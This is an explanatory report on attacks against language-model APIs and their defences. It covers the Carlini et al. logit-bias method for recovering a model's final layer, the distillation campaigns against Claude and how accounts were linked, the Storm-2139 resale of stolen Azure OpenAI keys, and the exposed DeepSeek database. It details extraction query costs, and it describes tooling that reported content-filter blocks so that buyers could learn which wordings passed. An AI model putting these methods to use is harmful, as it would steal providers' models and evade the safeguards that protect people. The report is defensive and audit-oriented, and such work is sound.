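Carlini and colleagues give the timeline in a web post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They notified the affected companies in December 2023 and gave them the customary 90 days. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted using logit bias together with log-probabilities. After OpenAI's change, the bias no longer affected the log-probabilities in the reply. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its API was not vulnerable.

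### Slowing the requests or limiting the replies

If each reply contains *K* log-probabilities, the attacker learns *K* − 1 scores per request, because one of the *K* belongs to the reference token. Recovering the final layer takes about *d* prompts and *V* scores for each. To find only the hidden dimension, slightly more than *d* scores per prompt are enough. The approximate totals are therefore

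requests for the layer ≈ *dV*/(*K* − 1)

requests for the dimension ≈ *d*²/(*K* − 1).

Doubling the vocabulary doubles the number of queries needed to recover the layer but doesn't change the number needed to find the hidden dimension. Doubling the hidden dimension doubles the queries needed for the layer and quadruples those needed to find the dimension. An API that returned 20 log-probabilities instead of five would cut both query counts by a factor of 4.75.

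For babbage-002, *d* is 1,536 and *V* is 101,281. With *K* = 5, recovering the layer takes about 39 million requests and finding the dimension takes about 590,000. Under the token bucket described earlier, which refills at one request a second, a single account would need 450 days for the layer and a week for the dimension. A hundred accounts would need four and a half days and about an hour and 40 minutes.

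Even these figures overstate how well the rate limit protects the model. Carlini and colleagues found that the bias could make the model repeat one token many times. Each repetition lengthens the prompt and so produces a new column of scores, four of which appear in the reply. One request can therefore replace many, although each repetition would still count toward a limit on output tokens.

Limiting the replies changes the number of requests needed for each score. The last column applies their measurements to babbage-002:

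| What the API offers | Requests per score | Requests for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias and five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 39 million |
| A bias of 0 or −1 and one log-probability | 1 | 156 million |
| Logit bias, no log-probabilities | 3.7 | 576 million |
| Log-probabilities, no logit bias | Method fails | – |

In the second case, the attacker lowers one token's score by a point and measures how much more likely the top token becomes. This is less precise than the original method and may need repeated requests. In the third case, the attacker adjusts the biases until a different token ranks first, and works out the scores from the biases needed.

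Separating the two features thus makes the attack about 15 times as expensive, which an attacker could offset by using 15 times as many accounts. Removing logit bias defeats this method regardless of the number of accounts, because the scores of unlikely tokens never appear. OpenAI chose a compromise. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), its API still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token in June 2025, so a customer could find other scores by trial and error.

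Carlini and colleagues also considered a rate limit that would cap the number of biased requests for any one prompt, so that nobody could collect *d* scores for it. To enforce the cap, the provider would have to remember every customer's prompts and pool them across accounts, which is a privacy risk. It would also have to choose a cap unrelated to *d*, since otherwise the cap would reveal the dimension.

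An output restriction is also easier to audit. The auditor can request log-probabilities with and without a large bias from each endpoint, including those for older models. If the bias changes them, that endpoint still has the old weakness. Testing whether a provider would notice a hundred linked accounts takes far more work. However, the restriction also takes the feature away from honest customers.

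### What the attack did not recover

The final layer of LLaMA 7B has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model. An attacker with only this layer couldn't run the model, because the other layers produce the hidden vectors that the final layer takes as input. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer beyond estimating the whole model's size from the layer's width. The attack differs from training a rival on the model's answers, which copies behaviour without recovering any weights, and from breaking into the provider's computers to take the whole file.

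The method works only on the final layer because the earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, which invalidate the rank argument. Theorists have since studied how to recover weights from attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) covers a simplified setting and has no immediate implications for commercial models.

Even completing the recovery of the final layer is expensive. Most models scale each hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last multiplication, so the scores lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who could locate that ellipse would narrow *M* down to a rotation or reflection. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimate the API cost at about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The amount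 of computation grows with the sixth power of *d*. Extrapolating from trials with at most 256 dimensions, they estimate that the computation would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion weights, though they caution that this is only a rough guide.

### What current APIs still reveal

Since 2024, providers have returned fewer log-probabilities, but researchers disagree about how few. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical commercial API returns one, for the token the model chose. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) used 20 from a single reply to infer the number format in which OpenAI's and Google's models computed their scores. An accompanying post, *precision extraction*, reports that no current frontier model from OpenAI, Google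 or Anthropic returns log-probabilities.

If an API returns sampled tokens, the rank argument still works, but it costs much more. Ellis and colleagues' attack, NightVision, sends strings of emoji, Braille and other unusual characters, which make the model spread its probability across many possible next tokens. It then samples the next token up to a million times for each prompt. The tokens that appear for every prompt in a large group form a table with no missing entries, and the attacker estimates the table's rank. To estimate the number of layers, NightVision times the model's response to long prompts, since the delay grows with the number of layers, the hidden dimension and the square of the prompt's length.

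On 32 open models, NightVision's estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. Four were exact and 12 were within 10%. For models with at least three billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. Nobody has shown that NightVision works on a commercial service, where varying hardware and traffic would disturb the timing.

Ellis and colleagues typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, and the attack cost 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 method. At $1 per million tokens, estimating a model's width would cost $400,000. At about 40 tokens per sample, it would also take about ten billion requests, which would take one account nearly five years at 4,000 requests a minute. Price and rate limits become a real obstacle when an API returns so little, although a hundred accounts could finish in under three weeks.

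Some estimates of a model's size need no log-probabilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) infers size from a model's answers to obscure factual questions, on the principle that storing more facts takes more weights. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives a lower bound on size from how well a model continues well-known texts. A provider can't block either method by removing a setting, because both use the answers that customers pay for. But they reveal only a model's approximate size and none of its weights.

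Replacing log-probabilities with a bare ranking of the tokens isn't a complete defence either. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) recovered an approximate final layer of Pythia 70M, a small open model, from full rankings alone. Even if an API doesn't return the ranking, customers who can ban tokens can reconstruct it by repeatedly banning the most likely token and seeing which one comes next. Carlini and colleagues had suggested such a ban list as a safer replacement for logit bias, but although it stops their attack, it still allows this one.

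A shorter token ranking can protect the weights and still help customers find out which model they were served. For Pythia 70M, the 370 most likely tokens in order were enough to tell the model from a close relative in half of the 100 rankings tested, while the attack on the weights needed about 16,000 tokens to be useful. An auditor who held the final layer could therefore check whether several rankings saved by a customer came from the model in the contract, which the customer can't do from the text alone. However, after one further training step, the Pythia model could no longer produce any of the full rankings tested, so an auditor using full rankings would need the final layer of every version the provider had served.

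## Copying Claude by collecting its answers (2026)

A rival can copy much of a model's behaviour without its log-probabilities, token rankings or weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student keeps its own design and weights but learns to respond more like the teacher. Customers pay for an API's answers, so a provider can't prevent distillation by restricting a setting, as OpenAI and Google did to protect their models' final layers.

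Distillation is common and often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic objects to others distilling its models without its consent. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*, Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from training an AI model on Claude's answers without permission, and its commercial terms forbid them from using the service to build a competing service.

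### From answers to a trained student

The developer writes prompts in an area where the student is weak, such as repairing faulty code, and saves the teacher's answer to each. It then trains the student to predict those answers one token at a time. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces

loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one at 0.9 adds only 0.1. Each training step adjusts the student's weights to lower the total. A company that distils its own model can also use the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, but the text alone is enough.

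Another method uses the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them against a list of criteria, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A score may take only a few tokens, so limiting output tokens does little to restrict this kind of copying.

### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February

In February 2026, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to three Chinese AI companies:

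| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | What Anthropic cites as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grades for other answers; inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, matching traffic patterns and timing; metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with software tools; coding; data analysis; computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
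| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Metadata, details of the infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

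Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It says the laboratories bought access from resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and also used them for unrelated customers' requests.

Anthropic has "high confidence" in its attributions, but it described its evidence without publishing the records. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites similar reports from other companies. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to copy its Gemini models. These reports make Anthropic's account more plausible, but they can't confirm its counts.

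### Why a limit on each account may never trigger

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. The token bucket described earlier, with 50 permits and one more each second, would let through 670 requests in a little over ten minutes. At the 4,000 requests a minute that Anthropic allows in its lowest standard tier, the same requests would take about ten seconds.

A spending cap is no more effective. If each answer has 1,000 tokens and output costs $10 per million tokens, 670 answers cost $6.70, just over 1% of the Start tier's $500 monthly cap. All 16 million answers would cost about $160,000.

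Some accounts must have handled far more exchanges than the average. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If there were 500, they averaged about 6,800 exchanges each, which would take less than two minutes at 4,000 requests a minute.

Anthropic could lower the limits, but limits low enough to stop a later campaign would also block some ordinary customers. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that the campaign, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds. An insurer that summarises 1,000 claim letters a day sends more.

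### What linking the accounts adds

A provider can instead look for accounts that the same people control. It can link any two accounts that share a payment card, send synchronized requests or carry the same identifying metadata. Accounts connected by a chain of links form a group. If account A shares a card with B, and B's metadata matches C's, all three belong to one group even though A and C have no direct link.

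Some links are much stronger than others. Suppose that one pair of accounts in 100,000 has a common operator. Such pairs share a card 30% of the time and unrelated pairs one time in a million. For synchronised timing, the rates are 50% and one in 1,000, because many honest customers also start their jobs on the hour. The odds that a pair has a common operator are then:

| What the two accounts share | Odds of a common operator |
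|---|---|
| Nothing known | 1 to 100,000 |
| Timing | 1 to 200 |
| A card | 3 to 1 |
| Both, if the signals are independent | 1,500 to 1 |

Timing alone would mostly accuse strangers, and a card alone would be wrong a quarter of the time. Together they are strong evidence.

A provider that has found a group can apply one limit to all of it. Under the same token bucket, the group could then send up to 86,450 requests a day, about 3% of the Alibaba campaign's reported peak.

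Grouping accounts also makes their prompts easier to judge. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Any business might send it, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, look much more like an attempt to collect training data. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such patterns and separate tools to detect coordination between accounts. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, since a group may be easier to recognise when several firms combine what each has seen.

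A single false link in a chain can merge two large groups of accounts. For example, a consultancy may use one card to pay for the accounts of 30 unrelated clients. A link is therefore a better reason for a person to review the accounts than for a program to close them.

### Checking customers before they get an account

Customer verification is meant to limit the number of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to open fraudulent accounts. If stricter checks made each false identity cost $50, 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, over seven times as much as the answers in the example above.

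Verification has no effect when the account belongs to a real customer. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) mentions stolen credit cards and API keys, as well as laboratories that bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Stolen keys are already linked to a verified customer. Purchased transcripts are even harder to detect because the original requests came from people who wanted the answers.

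### Seven laboratories in September, and the replies

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It raises the number of accused laboratories to seven. ClawBeat names Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and the phone maker Xiaomi among them. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, reports a total of nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns.

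Anthropic attributed 151 million of these, about three quarters, to Alibaba between May and July. In a June letter to US lawmakers, it had reported 29 million exchanges and 25,000 accounts, according to Ingham (2026) in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of "illicitly" extracting its Claude AI*. Comparing such totals requires knowing the dates they cover and the accounts they include.

The September accusations also concern the laboratories' own customers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes Anthropic's claim that laboratories passed customers' prompts to Claude and presented its answers as their own, exposing sensitive military and government data. If so, those customers were misled about which model answered them and which company held their text. Zhou and colleagues found no standard that addresses this kind of failure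 of service integrity.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by publication in June. It quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Just Security raises a related objection, that American laboratories trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

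Both objections concern whether it is fair to forbid distillation. They don't address whether the accounts were false, which is the question an auditor could answer from records.

### Why the reasoning is worth protecting

Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic normally gives customers a summary of this reasoning and hides the full text. Distillers want the full text because it contains the intermediate steps, which a student model can learn to imitate.

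Anthropic measured the difference between full reasoning and summaries by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, the student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 repairs to real software, and the student trained only on summaries scored 71.8%. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the 8.6-point gap is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks.

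In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security work, student models that learned from exact reasoning also did better than those that learned from summaries (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

Hiding the reasoning makes the copy worse but doesn't prevent copying. A distiller who had only summaries could still train a model that repaired more than seven in ten of the faults.

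### The defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The methods fall into three layers, the first of which restricts what customers can do with hidden reasoning.

The Claude API doesn't remember a conversation, so the customer's program sends the whole history back with each request. The history can include the model's earlier reasoning in "thinking blocks". Without further checks, someone could put the same block into one altered conversation after another and keep trying to make a model reveal it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how the API uses a signature on each block to make two checks:

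- **Which model is reading.** Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from earlier models, but they can't read its reasoning. The API silently drops any block that the current model may not read.
- **What came before.** The instructions, the list of tools and all messages before the block must be the same as when the model wrote it. If anything has changed, the API either rejects the request or drops that block and every later one.

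The second check applies by default only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, but holders of older accounts can opt in. This gives existing customers time to adapt their software, so an auditor should ask how much traffic still comes from accounts without the check. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic adds a rule that only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning.

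The next layer is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to make Claude repeat its hidden reasoning in some other form. In a typical design, a first stage that needs little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate second stage. If the first stage flags 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, the system blocks only 0.05% of honest requests. The second stage also misses some real attempts, so if each stage catches 95% of the attempts it checks, the two together catch about 90%.

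Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so the classifier blocks fewer than one honest request in 1,000. Even with a rate that low, many of its blocks could be mistakes if extraction attempts are rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, the classifier catches 90% of them, and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 attempts and 999 honest requests, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes.

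OpenAI has built similar defences. According to O'Shei, its classifiers look for leaked reasoning in what a model sends to outside tools, and its API drops reasoning when someone edits an earlier message. In OpenAI's own attack tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The last layer penalizes repeated attempts. Anthropic tightens the limits on accounts that keep trying and has banned tens of thousands, some less than two hours after they began. Since 24 September 2026, it has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

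Charging for failed attempts adds a great deal of protection to a good classifier but very little to a poor one, because the average cost of a success depends on how often attempts succeed. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, that average is *c*/*p*. At one cent an attempt, a success would cost about two cents at OpenAI's earlier success rate of 54%, and $5 at its later rate of 0.2%. If failed attempts were free, each success would cost one cent at either rate.

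A Just Security author doubts that technical defences can deter the laboratories, since copying brings large benefits and almost no legal or commercial penalty, and wants the US government to impose sanctions. Anthropic's charges raise the cost of copying, but a laboratory that saves years of development may be willing to pay it. Anthropic also warns that distillers will turn to less protected models if other providers don't build their own defences.

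### What an outside auditor would need

Anthropic has produced all these figures about its own service. To check them, an auditor would need access to records that customers and the public don't see:

| Figure | Evidence to ask for | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges | The account list, the rules for linking, and raw records for a sample that the auditor links again | Loose rules that sweep in honest customers |
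| Attribution to named companies | The metadata, and records from the partners who confirmed it | A reseller that serves several companies |
| Scores of 80.4% and 71.8% | The student's score before training, both sets of training data, and results from repeated runs | Different amounts of training; test tasks that the student had already seen |
| A fall of 90 to 99% | Weekly counts from before and after the change, all made by one method | Harvesting that Anthropic no longer detects |
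| False positives below 0.1% | A random sample of blocked requests, and the total number of requests | An average that hides a few badly affected customers |

The fall in harvested data is the hardest to confirm. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it knows about. Suppose distillers used to take 100 million tokens a week that it could detect and 10 million that it couldn't, and now take 5 million and 40 million, respectively. The detected amount would have fallen by 95%, but the total by only 59%. The count also leaves out ordinary answers and summaries, from which a student model can still learn.

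An auditor could run a test to estimate how much distillation Anthropic misses. The auditor would get the agreement of Anthropic's management but not warn the staff who look for distillation. They would then open a hundred accounts, send harmless questions with a common structure, and record how many of the accounts Anthropic linked and how soon. A good result would cover only that pattern of behaviour, but it would be evidence about undiscovered campaigns.

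The false-positive rate is easier to check, because the provider knows which requests it blocked. If the classifier blocks 0.15% of all requests, and reviewers judge half of a random sample of 400 blocked requests to be honest, then it wrongly blocks about 0.075% of all requests. But the reviewers have to read the prompts, and some customers' contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping them.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes using cloud systems that the customer controls to store the data needed to detect misuse. This would protect the insurer's claim letters from a break-in at Anthropic, but an auditor of Anthropic might need the insurer's permission to see why the classifier blocked one of the insurer's requests.

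### What the defences cost honest customers

Some customers have to change their software. If the insurer's program puts today's date in its standing instructions, the start of a conversation changes when it continues past midnight, and the reasoning written before midnight becomes invalid. Shortening old messages or changing the list of tools has the same effect. A developer who tests with an older account may see no error, even though the program fails for clients with newer accounts.

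Wrongful blocks add little to a customer's bill but can delay long tasks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends a million requests at a cent each pays $10 for the 1,000 requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. But a program that makes 200 requests to finish one task has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.999^200), if the errors are independent. Anthropic also earns some income from its own mistakes, and it measures the error rate that permits the charge. An outside check of that rate would therefore be worth having, even though the sums are small.

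Customers also can no longer see how the model reached its answer. O'Shei argues that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an automated process did, because the first sign of a failure often appears in the reasoning. A summary may leave out the step that would have revealed the problem. This most affects firms that let a model act without supervision, and their own auditors have less evidence to examine.

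The most serious harm would be accusing an innocent customer. On 24 November 2026, an anonymous author asked on Hacker News how a company could prove that it was not distilling Claude, or training a model on Claude's answers. According to the post, Anthropic had accused the company of doing this and given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The author said that the company trained no models, and suspected that the automated tests it ran whenever it changed its AI settings had prompted the accusation.

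Nothing in the complaint is proven. Cornelißen points out that its author didn't publish Anthropic's message or return to the discussion, and that Anthropic had made no public comment by 26 November. The mistake described in the complaint is still possible, because automated tests send many similar requests and save the answers, as a distiller does. Another participant reported that Anthropic's system had flagged a program for "reasoning extraction" while the program was working on tax forms.

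Several readers suggested that someone had stolen the company's API key. Even if that were true, Anthropic's terms would make the company responsible for everything done through its account. Cornelißen advises companies to use separate keys for live services and tests, to log the purpose of their requests, and to keep the history of their test programs. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a reporting tool, introduced on 29 October, that breaks down usage by key and by the user or program behind each request. The company could use this tool to show that the suspicious traffic came from its test key at the times it changed its settings.

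Such records can show where requests came from, but they can't prove that nobody later trained a model on the answers. The customer can respond properly only if the provider discloses which accounts, dates and patterns led to the accusation. An auditor could test how the provider handles these accusations like any other control, by taking a random sample of bans and checking whether a person reviewed the evidence before each one. The auditor could also check how many customers appealed, how long they waited and how often the provider had been wrong.

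According to 许, Anthropic has also given up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion is worth $10 million. Anthropic observes that a distiller is a paying customer, so a provider that does nothing keeps the income and avoids the expense of defence.

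## Stolen keys at Azure OpenAI and an open database at DeepSeek

Distillers want stolen API keys, and so do people who want to use a model without paying for it or get answers they wouldn't request under their own names. In 2024, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 sold such people access to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. Most of the public information about the group, including this account, comes from Microsoft, which sued it.

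### How the group resold Azure OpenAI

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using customers' API keys to make images its rules forbid. It concluded that a group had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

An Azure key is a string of 52 random letters and digits, which allows at least 10⁸⁰ combinations, so a thief has to find a key rather than guess one. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* (Microsoft, January 2025) that the group had collected keys from public websites. Microsoft is more cautious in the complaint, where it admits that it doesn't know how the group got all the keys. It adds that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in data from break-ins.

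A buyer's request for an image went through four steps:

1. The buyer typed a description into de3u, a program with a simple form for the settings of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator.
2. De3u sent the description to a relay server. Between them, the two programs supplied a stolen key and the address of the victim's Azure service.
3. Azure accepted the key, made the image and charged the victim's account.
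4. The relay saved the image on a server in Amazon's cloud and passed it to the buyer. The group's software could also remove the data in the file that identified Azure OpenAI as the source.

De3u also tried to stop Azure from rewriting the buyer's description, and it reported when the content filter blocked a description. Buyers could use these reports to learn which wordings passed the filter.

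Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who supplied them to others, often at several prices; and users. Many users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The size of the business is uncertain. An unverified tip emailed to Microsoft's lawyers put the number of users of one relay at more than 3,500.

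Three of the users in the complaint don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft first noticed the thefts because of forbidden images, so a thief who made only permitted images might have gone unnoticed. To catch such a thief, a provider or customer has to look for unusual patterns of use as well as forbidden content.

### Microsoft's lawsuit and its outcome

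Microsoft's case began in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The company sued ten people whose names it didn't know. The judge allowed it to seize a website that the group depended on, and the court made the filings public on 10 January 2025. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, the seizure let Microsoft redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators, and the company also got early access to evidence.

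On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft's claims include computer fraud, racketeering and misuse of its trademark. It also argues under copyright law that its key system protects copyrighted software, and that anyone who uses a stolen key is bypassing that protection. The law it cites allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts, and damages for 2,500 would be between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

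Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases up to June 2026, lists the outcome as a court-ordered seizure of the domains used to sell the access. The entry mentions no final judgment, damages or arrests, whereas the entry for a phishing service includes prison sentences in Egypt.

Microsoft stopped the group from using these particular keys by invalidating and replacing the customers' credentials, not through the lawsuit. It told the court that the fraud would have continued if it hadn't replaced them, and that it expected the group to start again if it obtained more keys. Microsoft dates the fraud from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024.

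### Five controls on a key

In the complaint, Microsoft quotes its advice that customers use keys only behind a firewall and where a data leak would do no harm. For live services, it advises them to switch to its identity service with role-based permissions, or else to monitor who has the keys and replace them regularly. But keys were the default login for most Azure services, so customers who changed nothing got the less safe option.

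Key rotation means replacing a key on a schedule and disabling the old one. If a thief copies a key at a random time and nobody notices, a 90-day schedule lets the thief use it for 45 days on average and 90 at most. A 30-day schedule reduces the average to 15 days. Rotation achieves little if a programmer puts each new key in the same public file as the last.

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, but not how often the thief can use it. Azure used one interface for setting up models and another for running them, and its API keys worked only for requests that handle content. A thief who had only a key therefore should not have been able to add an image generator that the customer hadn't set up. An insurer that used Azure to summarise letters, for example, could have protected itself from the group's image business by deleting any image model it didn't need.

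Secret scanning automatically searches code and documents for text in the format of a key. It works best before a programmer publishes the code, because thieves run the same search. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, a framework of AI agents, to search the code-sharing site GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in. The agents then acted inside the companies that had exposed the secrets. The owner has to revoke any key that has been public, because someone may have copied it and GitHub keeps older versions of the file. A scanner can't find a key that a thief took from a private system and never published.

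An alert warns the customer of unusual use, such as spending at ten times the normal rate or requests from a new country, but the thief can continue until somebody reads the alert and revokes the key. A spending cap stops the requests without anyone having to act.

### What one stolen key can cost

A thief using the insurer's key at $4 a minute, the rate in the earlier chatbot example, would cost the insurer $5,760 a day. The insurer normally spends about $167 a day, so it could set a daily cap of $300 and still have room for busy days. The thief would reach that cap after 75 minutes.

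Over *T* whole days, the loss is $5,760 × *T* without the cap and at most $300 × *T* with it. The table assumes that the insurer sends no requests of its own and that the provider sets no monthly cap:

| Time until someone revokes the key | Loss without a cap | Loss with a $300 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours, after an alert | $480 | $300 |
| Three days, over a long weekend | $17,280 | $900 |
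| 45 days, the average with 90-day rotation | $259,200 | $13,500 |

The cap makes little difference if the insurer responds to alerts quickly, but it prevents about 95% of the loss if nobody notices. Rotating keys is a poor defence against large bills on its own, because a thief can run one up in 45 days.

With a cap on the whole account, once the thief has spent the day's $300, the insurer's own requests also fail until the next day. A separate cap for each key would at least keep a thief with a test key from stopping the live service. The provider also has to count spending promptly, because if it updates the total once an hour, the thief can overshoot the cap by up to $240.

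Companies with higher limits can lose money much faster. The security industry calls this kind of theft "LLMjacking". Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports underground markets for access to language models and fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. At the insurer's $5,760 a day, a thief would take about 52 days to run up $300,000.

### The audit test for stolen keys

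An auditor can test a customer's defences with a key that has a very small spending limit. The auditor tries to publish a code file containing the key and records whether a scanner blocks it. If the file goes public, the auditor measures how long it takes someone to revoke the key. The auditor also searches all existing code, including old versions, for real keys. That search would have found the key of any Azure customer that had left it in public code.

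It would not have found keys stolen in a break-in. To check whether a stolen key would work, the auditor sends a request with a valid key from a computer outside the customer's network. If the provider accepts the request, a thief could use the key from anywhere. Restricting the key to the customer's own internet addresses would have made it useless to Storm-2139's relay, unless the group had also broken into the customer's network.

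The customer should then list all its keys, with the owner, creation date, permissions and last use of each. The auditor compares this list with the provider's records to check that it is complete. If the policy requires replacing keys every 90 days, a 14-month-old key is a failure even if nobody has stolen it.

The auditor can test the provider's monitoring by sending harmless requests with one test key from 50 different IP addresses. These requests should not trigger the content filter, so only monitoring of usage patterns can raise an alert.

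### The open database at DeepSeek

Storm-2139 used stolen keys, but in January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security firm, got into a database without a key or a password. It belonged to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that Anthropic later accused of distilling Claude.

DeepSeek had just become famous for its R1 reasoning model, and Wiz wanted to check how well its systems were protected from outsiders. The researchers first listed about 30 DeepSeek addresses on the public internet. Most led to ordinary pages, such as the chatbot, a status page and the API documentation.

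The researchers then checked more of each computer's ports, the numbered channels on which it accepts connections. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, but two of DeepSeek's addresses also accepted connections on ports 8123 and 9000. These ports led to a ClickHouse database, a type companies often use to store logs. The researchers had found it within minutes of starting, and they used its built-in web page for typing commands to list its tables.

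One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and API keys in plain text, the names of internal API endpoints, and details of how DeepSeek's systems worked. One conversation can produce many entries, and some entries contain no conversation, so the entry count doesn't show how many chats were exposed. Wiz didn't say whether the keys belonged to customers or to DeepSeek's own programs.

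Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it and changed or deleted the logs. Depending on the settings, an intruder might also have been able to read passwords and files from the server. Wiz didn't test this, because it chose not to run intrusive commands on someone else's system.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how long the database was open. The logs began on 6 January, and Fortune (2025) dates Wiz's announcement to a Wednesday, which was 29 January. The exposure may have been shorter or longer than the 23 days between those dates, because DeepSeek may have opened the database to the internet long after the first log entry, or opened it earlier and deleted older entries.

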